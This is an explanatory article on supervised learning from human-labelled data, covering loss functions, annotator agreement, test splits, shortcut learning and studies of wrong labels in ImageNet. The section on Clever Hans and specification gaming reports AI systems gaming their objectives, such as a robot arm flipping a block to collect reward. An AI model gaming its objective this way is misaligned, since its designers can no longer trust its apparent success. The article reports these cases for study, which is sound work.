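# Supervised learning from human-labelled data, and the errors, biases and brittleness models inherit from it

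## How a model learns from labelled examples

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a computer fits a mathematical function to examples that come with answers, so that the function can predict the answers to new examples. A bank can fit such a function to past card payments, each recorded as legitimate or fraudulent, and a hospital can fit one to X-rays that each come with a diagnosis. The recorded answer is called the example's label. Usually a person assigned it, or at least set the criteria for it. People who assign labels, often paid workers hired online, are called annotators.

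The method goes back to the 1950s. In 1957, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early algorithm for sorting inputs into two classes. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Highleyman was arguably the first to propose empirical risk minimisation, the principle behind most supervised learning today, and applied it to optical character recognition. Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave the principle its modern form in the 1970s. The principle is to choose the function with the smallest average error on the available examples. A function chosen this way will use whatever predicts the labels in those examples, which may be what the designers intended, but can also be an annotator's habit or an accident of data collection.

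### Inputs, labels and loss

For a spam filter, each example is an email, and the input, x, is a list of numbers describing it. To keep the arithmetic simple, x here is a single number, the count of words in the email that appear on a list of suspicious words. The label, y, is 1 if an annotator marked the email as spam and 0 if not. The model is a function f that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn x into a prediction. The model worked through below has two parameters, while a large neural network has billions.

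A loss function L(y, f(x)) measures how far a prediction is from the label. The average of the loss over all n training examples is the training loss, or empirical risk, and training is a search for the function with the lowest one:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, present this average as a stand-in for the expected loss over every possible example. A model's designers want that expected loss to be low, but they can't calculate it because nobody knows the probability distribution from which the examples come. They therefore minimise the loss on a sample and hope that the two quantities stay close.

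The obvious loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. It is also nearly useless for training. A small change to a parameter usually flips no answers at all, so the error count stays flat and gives no indication of which way to adjust. Designers therefore use a smoother substitute, most often the cross-entropy loss. If p is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1, then

$$L(y, p) = -\big(y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\big)$$

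For each example, one of the two terms drops out because either y or 1 − y is zero. For an email with label 1, the loss is −log p (with the natural logarithm), so it is largest when the model is confident in the wrong answer. The loss is 0.01 when the model gives spam a probability of 0.99, 0.69 at 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01.

Duarte and colleagues explain that the function that minimises expected cross-entropy gives, for each input, the probability that the label is 1. Suppose ten emails have identical inputs and annotators marked seven of them as spam. The average loss on those ten is −(0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)), and setting the derivative to zero gives p = 0.7. The result is the same whether the other three were legitimate newsletters or spam that an annotator missed, because the loss depends only on the labels.

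### One training step by hand

Logistic regression is about the simplest model that uses this loss. It multiplies the input by a weight w, adds a bias b, and squeezes the result into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(wx + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Gradient descent trains the model by calculating the slope of the loss for each parameter, meaning how fast the loss rises as the parameter rises. It then moves the parameter a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls how far the parameter moves. For logistic regression with cross-entropy, the slope is (p − y)x for the weight and p − y for the bias.

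For example, an email with two suspicious words and the label "spam" has x = 2 and y = 1. Training starts with w = 0 and b = 0 and uses a learning rate of 0.5. The model's first prediction is σ(0) = 0.50, and the loss is −log 0.50 = 0.69. The error p − y is −0.5, so the slope is −1 for the weight and −0.5 for the bias. To lower the loss, the update subtracts half of each slope from the matching parameter, so w becomes 0.5 and b becomes 0.25. With the new parameters, wx + b = 1.25, the prediction is σ(1.25) ≈ 0.78, and the loss drops to 0.25.

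Now suppose the annotator had clicked the other button. The email and the starting point are the same, but y = 0.

| | Label 1 (spam) | Label 0 (not spam) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the step | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Loss before the step | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Error, p − y | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| New weight | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| New bias | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Prediction after the step | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Loss after the step | 0.25 | 0.25 |

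If the label is reversed, the parameters move exactly as far in the opposite direction, and the loss improves by the same amount. The procedure has no way to detect a mistaken label, because the label is its only source of information about which answer is right.

A real training run repeats this step many thousands of times over many examples. A neural network uses the same error term, p − y, and passes it back through its layers. The repetition offers some protection against random labelling errors. If ninety of a hundred copies of the email above are labelled correctly and ten wrongly, the average slope for the weight at the starting point is −0.8 instead of −1, so the model still moves in the right direction, but less far. Systematic errors are worse because they all push the model in one direction, and it learns their pattern. Both kinds occur even in standard datasets such as ImageNet,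 a large collection of labelled photographs.

### How people make the labels

Labels mostly come from small teams of experts or large groups of volunteers, according to *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023). Paid crowd workers do much of the rest. The project's designers write guidelines that define each label. Two or more annotators then label the same batch independently, and the designers measure how often they agree. If agreement is poor, lecture slides from the University of North Carolina recommend reviewing the disagreements, clarifying the guidelines and trying again. The annotators label the remaining data only once agreement passes a chosen threshold.

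Raw agreement flatters annotators, since two people pressing buttons at random will agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 emails, agree on 80, and each mark half as spam. By chance, they would both choose "spam" on a quarter of the emails and "not spam" on another quarter, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. On a widely used scale from Landis and Koch, which the UNC slides reproduce, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial".

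The same 80% agreement can mean much less when one label is rare. If each annotator marks only one email in ten as spam, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls slightly below zero. Kappa measures consistency, so two annotators who misread the guidelines in the same way will score a perfect 1.

When annotators disagree, the usual way to settle on a label is a majority vote. This removes scattered errors well when the annotators are competent and make their mistakes independently. If each is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. But voting also reinforces errors that most annotators share. On a hard item where each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five only 32%. Wong, Paritosh and Bollacker examined nine test sets of items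 that people find difficult to label, and in three of them majority votes of five had zero reliability, meaning that the winning labels were statistically random.

Votes also cost money, since five annotators per item cost five times as much as one. In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the cost by predicting which responses will disagree with the majority label and cancelling those tasks before anyone does them. This is sensible if the majority label is what one wants, but Cabitza and colleagues doubt that it always is. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) show that the majority label hides how much raters disagreed. Two online comments can both be labelled "toxic" even if raters were almost evenly split on one and nearly unanimous on the other.

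Korn and Welty simulated thousands of ways to spend an annotation budget, varying the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500. One to five raters per item is common practice, but they found that reliable results which reflect the spread of opinion often need more than ten. When the goal was only to check models against the majority vote, extra items helped more than extra raters.

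The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* goes further, stating that with unreliable annotators, a single noisy label per item is optimal for benchmarking. A little algebra makes this plausible. If a fraction e of binary labels is wrong at random, a model with true accuracy a will appear to have accuracy e + a(1 − 2e). With one label in ten wrong, models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% will score 82% and 74%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. This argument fails if the errors follow a pattern that only one of the models has learned.

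### Training, validation and test sets

Low training loss is weak evidence that a model will do well on new examples, because a flexible enough model can memorise the ones it was trained on. Designers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them to test the model. Moritz Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

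Practitioners usually split the labelled data three ways. They fit the parameters on the training set, choose among candidate models on the validation set (for example, between two network designs or two learning rates), and measure the chosen model once on the test set. Course notes from Dalhousie University, *Train/validation/test splits & cross-validation*, suggest using 60–70% of the data for training and 15–20% for each of the others. They give a cautionary example of a team that reports 99.7% accuracy for a fraud detector after trying successive designs on the same test set.

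The third set is needed because choosing among models is a mild form of fitting. Suppose twenty models guess at random on 100 test examples with two equally common labels. Each should get about 50 right, but the best of the twenty will typically get about 59, so a team that reports only the best score will report an ability the model doesn't have. Runestone Academy's introductory text *The Data Split* therefore has the team choose the model with the lowest validation error and keep a completely separate set for the published figure.

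If test examples are drawn at random from some distribution and were not used in building the model, the model's average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss over that distribution. With 1,000 examples and a measured accuracy of 90%, the standard error is about one percentage point. This estimate applies to future examples only if they come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of input appear as often as in the test set and have the same relation to the labels. Randomly splitting one dataset ensures that the training and test sets share a distribution, but it doesn't ensure that data from outside the dataset will share it too.

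Duarte and colleagues use the term distribution shift for a mismatch between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on. Their discussion of class frequencies gives an example. Suppose the spam filter is trained on equal numbers of spam and honest emails, and gives some email a 0.9 probability of being spam. If the filter is then used in an office where one email in a hundred is spam, the correct probability for that email is about 0.08, even if spam looks exactly as it did before. Bayes' theorem can correct for this shift when both frequencies are known, but most shifts have no such formula. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) says the same-distribution assumption is rarely justified in real settings, and repeats another researcher's description of it as "the big lie in machine learning".

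Held-out accuracy measures agreement with the labels, which may be wrong. The test labels usually come from the same annotators, under the same guidelines, as the training labels. If the guidelines wrongly class every charity appeal as spam, a model that learned this mistake will be marked correct for repeating it, however large the test set is. An external test, on examples from a different source, can expose some of what the held-out test misses, provided that source does not share the same flaws.

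### Many rules fit the same labels

Even perfect labels may not determine which features a model learns to rely on. Suppose a model uses two features, each either +1 or −1, that always have the same value in the training data. A model with weights 2 and 0 relies entirely on the first feature, and a model with weights 0 and 2 relies entirely on the second. They make identical predictions on every training example, so they have identical loss, and the labels give no reason to prefer either. Their predictions differ only when the features disagree. If the first feature is +1 and the second is −1, the first model's score is +2 and the second model's is −2.

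Duarte and colleagues note that when a large neural network has many more parameters than it needs, a large region of parameter settings brings the training loss to zero. The details of the optimisation procedure determine which of these settings the network ends up with.

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these labels, based on shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars) or position. The network scored very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the objects to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to classify them by position.

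The link between position and category is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the dataset but not in general. A decision rule that relies on such a link is a shortcut, and it fails outside the dataset. All three rules would pass a standard held-out test, because a random split gives the test pictures the same arrangement as the training pictures. Collecting more pictures of the same sort would not have helped. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, a type that processes every region of an image in the same way, could not have taken this particular shortcut. So the choice of model matters as well as the data. Researchers have since used photographs of birds with misleading backgrounds to study why training so often settles on the shortcut when a better rule fits equally well.

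### Clever Hans and specification gaming

The standard story about shortcuts is that of a horse named Hans. In Berlin in 1904, he seemed able to read, spell, do arithmetic and name musical notes, and he answered by tapping a hoof. His owner, Mr. von Osten, had trained him patiently and apparently in good faith, rewarding correct answers with bread, carrot or sometimes sugar.

In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse Hans by alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When Hans had to tap out a number printed on a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time if not. For addition, two people each whispered a number into his ear, so that neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the answers.

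Pfungst next fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 6% when he certainly could not. The signal turned out to be a movement of the head. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Onlookers who did not know about the movement never noticed it, however closely they watched.

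In machine learning terms, Hans had passed his held-out tests. He answered new questions correctly as long as the questioner knew the answer, and before Pfungst nearly every questioner did. Pfungst changed the test distribution by including questioners who did not know the answer. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates "Clever Hans behaviour" in a model with reliance on a shortcut, though it places the horse's cue in the questioner's face, whereas Pfungst found it in the movement of the head.

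Hans is also an example of specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designers intended. Von Osten wanted arithmetic but rewarded the right number of taps, and Hans found a way to produce the taps without doing the arithmetic. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. In one case, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

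Some authors use "specification gaming" only for agents that pursue a reward. A 2026 course at the University of Illinois treats it and "clever Hans" as other names for reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Others also apply the term to classifiers that satisfy their labels in an unintended way. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines it for machine learning algorithms in general, and points out that making few mistakes on a set of labelled images is only a proxy for classifying any image correctly. It discusses a tool that Amazon trained on the résumés of people it had already hired. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés containing words such as "women's", so it imitated past hiring fairly well but was a poor way to find strong candidates. According to Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018), Krakovna's list of examples also includes a classifier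 for edible and poisonous mushrooms that had learned only that the two kinds arrived in alternating order.

The disagreement is partly about what a specification includes. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reserve the term specification gaming for cases in which the designers' specification is flawed, and argue that a system can come to pursue the wrong goal even when the specification is correct. Every label in the star-and-moon dataset was correct, so if the specification consists only of the labels and the loss, the network's reliance on position is the kind of failure they describe. If it also includes the choice of training pictures, the specification was flawed and the reliance on position counts as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues lean towards this wider reading, since they count the choice of training environment as part of specifying a task.

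### Where labelled data remain in use

The largest current models begin training without human-labelled data. A language model first learns to predict the next word of ordinary text, an objective that "freed training data from human annotation", according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The mathematics hardly changes, because the next word serves as the label and the loss is still cross-entropy. Image models can also learn a good deal from unlabelled pictures.

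Slides from UMass Amherst describe ChatGPT as trained first to predict text and then to maximise quality ratings that people provide. Developers often replace those people with a reward model, which they train on human comparisons of answers. They also still usually use labelled examples to train single-purpose systems in areas such as medical imaging, content moderation and fraud detection. Developers need labels to measure how good any of these models are, too. Researchers compare models against human ratings (Korn and Welty, 2026), and a wrong label in a test set counts against every model that gets the item right.

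## ImageNet: wrong and missing labels in a standard image dataset

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show. A group at Princeton University introduced it in 2009, and from 2010 a yearly competition tested how well programs could name the object in each photograph. Since 2012 the competition version has had the same 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers kept the test labels secret, so researchers normally report accuracy on the validation set. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), validation accuracy is still the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition, and most researchers still use the original labels.

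Estimates of the share of those labels that are wrong range from 0.3% to about 20%. Much of the gap comes from differences in how the teams asked the question.

### One question per photograph

The category names come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges them from general to specific. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009, *ImageNet*) entered the names into several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about 10% of image search results are accurate, so they collected more than 10,000 candidate images per category on average. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to pick out the images that matched each category.

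The workers looked at a set of candidate photographs next to the definition of one category, and marked each photograph that contained the object, however cluttered the scene. Several workers voted on each photograph, and it entered the dataset if enough of them said yes. The number of votes needed depended on the category. Two yes votes and no objections meant a 97% chance that a photograph showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes.

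A photograph's label is therefore usually the name the researchers typed into the search engine. Volkov and colleagues show one labelled "computer mouse" that also contains a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone, a T-shirt and a window shade, all of them ImageNet categories. Nobody asked the workers about those other objects, so a model that answers "desk" is marked wrong. The competition reduced this problem by scoring the best of several guesses, but the accuracy figure researchers usually quote allows only one.

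Workers answering a yes-or-no question also tend to accept lookalikes. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a different snake that non-experts can hardly distinguish from it. Volkov's team confirmed this by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. A worker who sees a sandy snake beside the definition of a horned viper has little reason to say no, and a majority vote doesn't help when the voters make the same mistake.

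ImageNet's builders, Deng and colleagues, had a separate group verify photographs from 80 categories, and 99.7% passed. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, checked 1,500 of the competition's test images themselves and found five errors, so again 99.7% were correct. But verifying an existing label is much the same task as the original workers had, so the checkers were liable to accept the same lookalikes, and they had no reason to list the other objects in the scene.

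### A second test set and an argument about it

The first serious doubts about ImageNet scores concerned overuse of the test images rather than the labels. Researchers had been choosing among models by their scores on the same 50,000 photographs for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images, ImageNetV2, to find out how much this had inflated the scores (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They copied the original procedure as closely as they could, using photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and giving Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions.

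Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues estimated that the drop equalled about five years of progress.

Conventional wisdom blamed overfitting to the old test images. Recht and colleagues considered three possible causes: chance, adaptation to the old images, and some difference between the two sets of photographs. Chance was easy to dismiss, since sampling error on 10,000 images is about one point either way. If adaptation were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had tuned them after years of feedback from the same test set. They lost slightly less. A straight line fits the results well:

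$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

On this line, a model with 70% accuracy on the old images gets 57.5% on the new ones, and a model with 80% gets 68.6%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. Keeping only the easiest images from their candidate pool restored the original accuracies almost exactly.

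This is good evidence against overfitting that grew from one generation of models to the next. It is weaker evidence against a fixed amount of overfitting shared by all the models, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope. Mislabelling is unlikely to explain why ImageNetV2 is harder than the original validation set. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports that a human relabelling found 11.9% of ImageNetV2's labels wrong, while a relabelling of the original validation set by a similar method found 15.7% wrong. Building ImageNetV2 did show how sensitive scores are to the way people select photographs, since two teams that follow the same written procedure can produce test sets on which the same model's scores differ by more than ten points.

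### Using a model to find wrong labels

Checking 50,000 photographs by hand is expensive. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, therefore had a program pick out the suspicious ones first. They used confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, had set out two years earlier. It works as follows:

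1. A classifier gives each image a probability for every category. It must not have trained on that image, or it may simply have memorised the label.
2. For each category j, the program takes all the images labelled j and averages the probability that the classifier gives to j. This average is the category's threshold.
3. For each image, the program finds the categories whose probability reaches their own threshold, and takes the most probable of them. If that category differs from the label, the image is a suspect.
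4. The program counts the suspects for every pair of label and likely true category, and scales the counts up to estimate how many labels in the dataset are wrong. It then ranks the images by how far the probability of the label falls below that of the best alternative, and takes that many from the top.

In symbols, the threshold for category j is

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat{p}(j; x)$$

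where X_j is the set of images labelled j. Say the thresholds are 0.6 for "fox" and 0.8 for "dog", and a photograph labelled "fox" gets probabilities of 0.10 for fox and 0.85 for dog. Only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the program counts the image as a dog with a fox's label. Had the classifier given 0.7 to dog, the program would have left the label alone, even though dog was still the likeliest answer. The separate thresholds are there because classifiers are often overconfident about some categories, and a plain "most probable category" rule would accuse too many labels of belonging to them.

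The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true category, not on the particular photograph. This is reasonable up to a point, since a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub". But the assumption ignores that a blurred photograph of a leopard is also more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than a sharp one.

The program flagged 5,440 images in ImageNet's validation set. Northcutt and colleagues showed each one to five Mechanical Turk workers, who could choose the given label, the program's suggestion, both or neither. For 2,916 images, or 5.8% of the validation set, fewer than three workers chose the given label alone. A majority chose the program's suggestion for 1,428 of these, both labels for 597 and neither for 293. The other 598 had no majority. Nine other well-known datasets also had errors, and the average error rate across all ten was at least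 3.3%.

The 6% is a lower bound, because nobody had yet checked the images the program had not flagged. Experts then examined a sample of flagged and unflagged images, spending 67 seconds on each, compared with the crowd workers' five. They found problems with 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones. Since there are about eight times as many unflagged images, they contain roughly three quarters of all the errors, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate to nearly 20%.

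It is not very surprising that confident learning misses so much. The classifier learned from labels that people had collected in the same way as the ones it checks, so where those labels are consistently wrong, it will tend to predict the same wrong labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning finds in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten categories, also do not match well with those that people recognise.

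### Relabelling the whole validation set

Two projects have relabelled the whole validation set. In 2020, Lucas Beyer and colleagues published ReaL, which used a set of models to propose categories for each photograph. Where every model's prediction matched the original label, no person checked it. Human raters accepted or rejected the proposed categories for the other photographs, about half of the set. A photograph can have several accepted labels or none, and a prediction counts as correct if it matches any of them. By Guo's count, the original label is wrong for 15.7% of images under ReaL. ReaL's weakness is that raters could accept only categories that a model had proposed.

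For ReImageNet, released in August 2026, Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague started the labelling from scratch. They trained seven annotators, none of whom specialised in identifying species, and divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones so that nobody had to keep the whole list in mind. Before labelling a group, an annotator studied each category's photographs and wrote a working definition of the category. The definitions were needed because the category names are often misleading. "Tiger cat", for example, contains striped domestic cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers.

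The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to any of the 1,000 categories. A detection program suggested some boxes, and OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with text, supplied its twenty top-ranked categories. The annotators could accept, change or ignore any of these suggestions. For animals and plants, they consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs.

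The team first told annotators to label every visible object. Annotators zoomed in and found socks and car wheels a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person had looked. The team then limited the labels to objects that stand out on first viewing. Similar questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, so the team added tags for toys and drawings, reflections, crowds, and objects that people can identify only by reading text. Because the rules changed along the way, the annotators are now going over the images a second time.

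ReImageNet sorts the validation set as follows:

| What the annotators found | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One category, and the original label is right | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| Several categories, including the original label | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| One category, and the original label is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several categories, none of them the original label | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet category at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

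The last three rows add up to 6,036 wrong labels, or 12%. The two rows for photographs with several categories add up to 33.3%. Only 57% of the photographs fit the competition's definition of the task, with one category present and the correct label.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Check | Share of original labels wrong |
|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues; Russakovsky and colleagues | 0.3% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, flagged images only | at least 5.8% |
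| Northcutt and colleagues, with expert review | nearly 20% |
| ReaL | 15.7% |
| ReImageNet | about 12% |

Much of the disagreement is over what counts as an error. If a photograph shows a desk and a mouse and the label is "mouse", ReImageNet counts the label as right but incomplete. Northcutt and colleagues counted it as an error if the reviewers chose "both". Such cases made up more than half of the errors their experts found among unflagged images. Without them, the expert figures imply that about 9% of labels are wrong, not far from ReImageNet's 12%.

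The ReaL and ReImageNet labels differ for other reasons. ReaL's raters rejected every proposed category for 6% of the images, perhaps in some cases because no model had proposed the right one. ReImageNet's annotators could label anything they noticed, but they worked with revised definitions and skipped objects that don't stand out.

Guo compared ReaL and ReImageNet on the 48,912 images for which ReImageNet's annotators reached a decision. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of these images. Under both, 3,008 labels are wrong; another 2,402 are wrong only under ReImageNet, and another 4,448 only under ReaL. Because most labels are right under both, a lot of agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.39, just short of "moderate" on the usual scale. So the overall error rate is known to within a few percentage points, but whether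 any particular label is wrong is much less certain.

Some photographs may have no right label. Volkov and colleagues show two pictures of white cream on skin, one labelled as sunscreen. Either could show sunscreen or body paint, and a viewer can only guess from the beach or festival in the background.

### Random errors and systematic errors

How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If 10% of the labels on 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs are flipped at random, a classifier that is right 95% of the time will score 86%. Of its 950 right answers, 95 will be marked wrong, and five of its 50 wrong answers will be marked right, for a total of 855 + 5 = 860. Even a perfect classifier would score only 90%. Anyone who knows the error rate can recover the classifier's true accuracy: (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95.

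Random errors in the training labels do surprisingly little to the best rule. If photographs of a certain kind show a dog with probability p, and a fraction e of all labels flip at random, then the probability that the label says "dog" is

$$\tilde{p} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

As long as e is below one half, this is above 0.5 exactly when p is above 0.5, so the best guess for every photograph stays the same. The model will be less confident than it should be. With 10% noise, for example, it learns to give a probability of 0.9 to a photograph that certainly shows a dog. It will also need more examples, but with enough of them it can learn the right rule even when the labels are often wrong.

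Systematic errors, by contrast, can change which answer the model learns. Suppose annotators call 20% of dogs "cat" and never make the opposite mistake. If p is the probability that a photograph shows a dog, the probability that it is labelled "dog" is 0.8p, which passes 0.5 only when p is above 0.625. The model therefore learns to answer "cat" when p is between 0.5 and 0.625, even though the animal is more likely to be a dog. The effect is worse when the errors are concentrated in one recognisable kind of photograph. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 of ImageNet's missile images carry the label of the broader category "projectile". If most photographs of missiles had that label, the model would minimise its loss by answering "projectile" for a missile, and collecting more photographs in the same way would only make it more confident in that answer.

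Experiments with artificial label errors are consistent with this. In the paper that introduced confident learning, Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% to 70% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, unevenly across categories, and tested the resulting models on clean labels. Other training methods lost accuracy when the errors were concentrated in fewer pairs of categories. Using confident learning to remove suspect labels before training was less affected, and it outperformed seven other methods. However, the test favoured confident learning because the artificial errors depended only on the true category, as the method assumes. Cleaning ImageNet's real training labels in the same way raised accuracy only moderately.

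The confirmed label errors in ImageNet are mostly systematic. In their test-set study, Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 trained models on the 1,428 images with a clear corrected label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels but 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning patterns in the labels, including the annotators' mistakes. Over the full validation set, correcting the errors hardly changed the ranking.

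The comparison favours models that resemble ResNet-50, the network that flagged those images and proposed the corrected labels. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place. ReImageNet provides a fairer test because its annotators looked at every image, not only those a model had flagged. The accuracies below exclude photographs with no valid category, and the last column covers only the 2,763 photographs with one category and a wrong original label.

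| Type of model | Model | Original labels | ReImageNet | Change | Where the original label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models | GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.10 | 46.1% |
| | Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.09 | 45.7% |
| | Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% | +5.39 | 45.9% |
| Image–text matching models | SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% | +2.99 | 43.7% |
| | SigLIP2 | 85.8% | 88.4% | +2.61 | 43.0% |
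| Supervised on ImageNet labels | EffNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | +1.16 | 36.7% |
| | EffNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% | +0.70 | 36.3% |
| | EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.05 | 35.6% |

The supervised models are the most accurate overall but the least accurate where the original label is wrong, as one would expect if they had learned ImageNet's mistakes from its training set. EVA-02 is the clearest case. Its answer matches the original label on 43,943 photographs. The original label is correct on at most 42,570 of these, so EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the label on at least about 1,370. That could happen on only 4,150 photographs, so it repeated ImageNet's error on at least about a third of them. With 1,000 categories to choose from, it would almost never do that by accident.

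The multimodal models' gains are probably inflated, however. ReImageNet's scoring accepts any valid category in a photograph, which makes the task easier, and the annotators saw model suggestions, which may have biased the new labels towards similar models. To address the first problem, Volkov and colleagues cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object. On these crops, EVA-02 scored 77.8% and a larger version of SigLIP2 scored 78.9%, so the supervised model's lead disappeared. The crops differ from the training images of a model trained on whole photographs, which may partly explain the change.

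### Tests made of images that models get wrong

Wrong labels cause more trouble in tests that researchers build from model failures. When most models do well on a test, researchers often keep only the examples that models still get wrong, hoping that these are hard. But a model that answers correctly is also marked wrong when the label is wrong, and this will keep happening however good the model becomes.

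Guo measured the effect with 103 publicly available classifiers, using ReImageNet to decide which labels were wrong. Sixty-six of the classifiers were supervised models trained on ImageNet labels, and all 66 got the same 1,892 validation images wrong. Leaving out images that ReImageNet's annotators were unsure about, 61% of these shared errors had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. (ReImageNet's own figure for the whole set is 12% because it does not leave those images out.) When ReaL was used instead to decide which labels were wrong, the 61% rose to 69%.

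The arithmetic is simple. If π is the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that survive the selection, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo's figures imply that about 21% of wrongly labelled images have labels that none of the 66 models predicts, compared with 1.6% of correctly labelled ones. Among images whose labels a single ResNet-50 fails to predict, 28% are wrongly labelled, and each time a stricter filter halves the number of images selected, that percentage rises by a factor of about 1.4.

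Another 26% of the images whose label none of the 66 models predicted were correctly labelled but showed several labelled objects. These images may not be hard, because a model might have named one of the other objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object, which are what a designer of hard tests is looking for.

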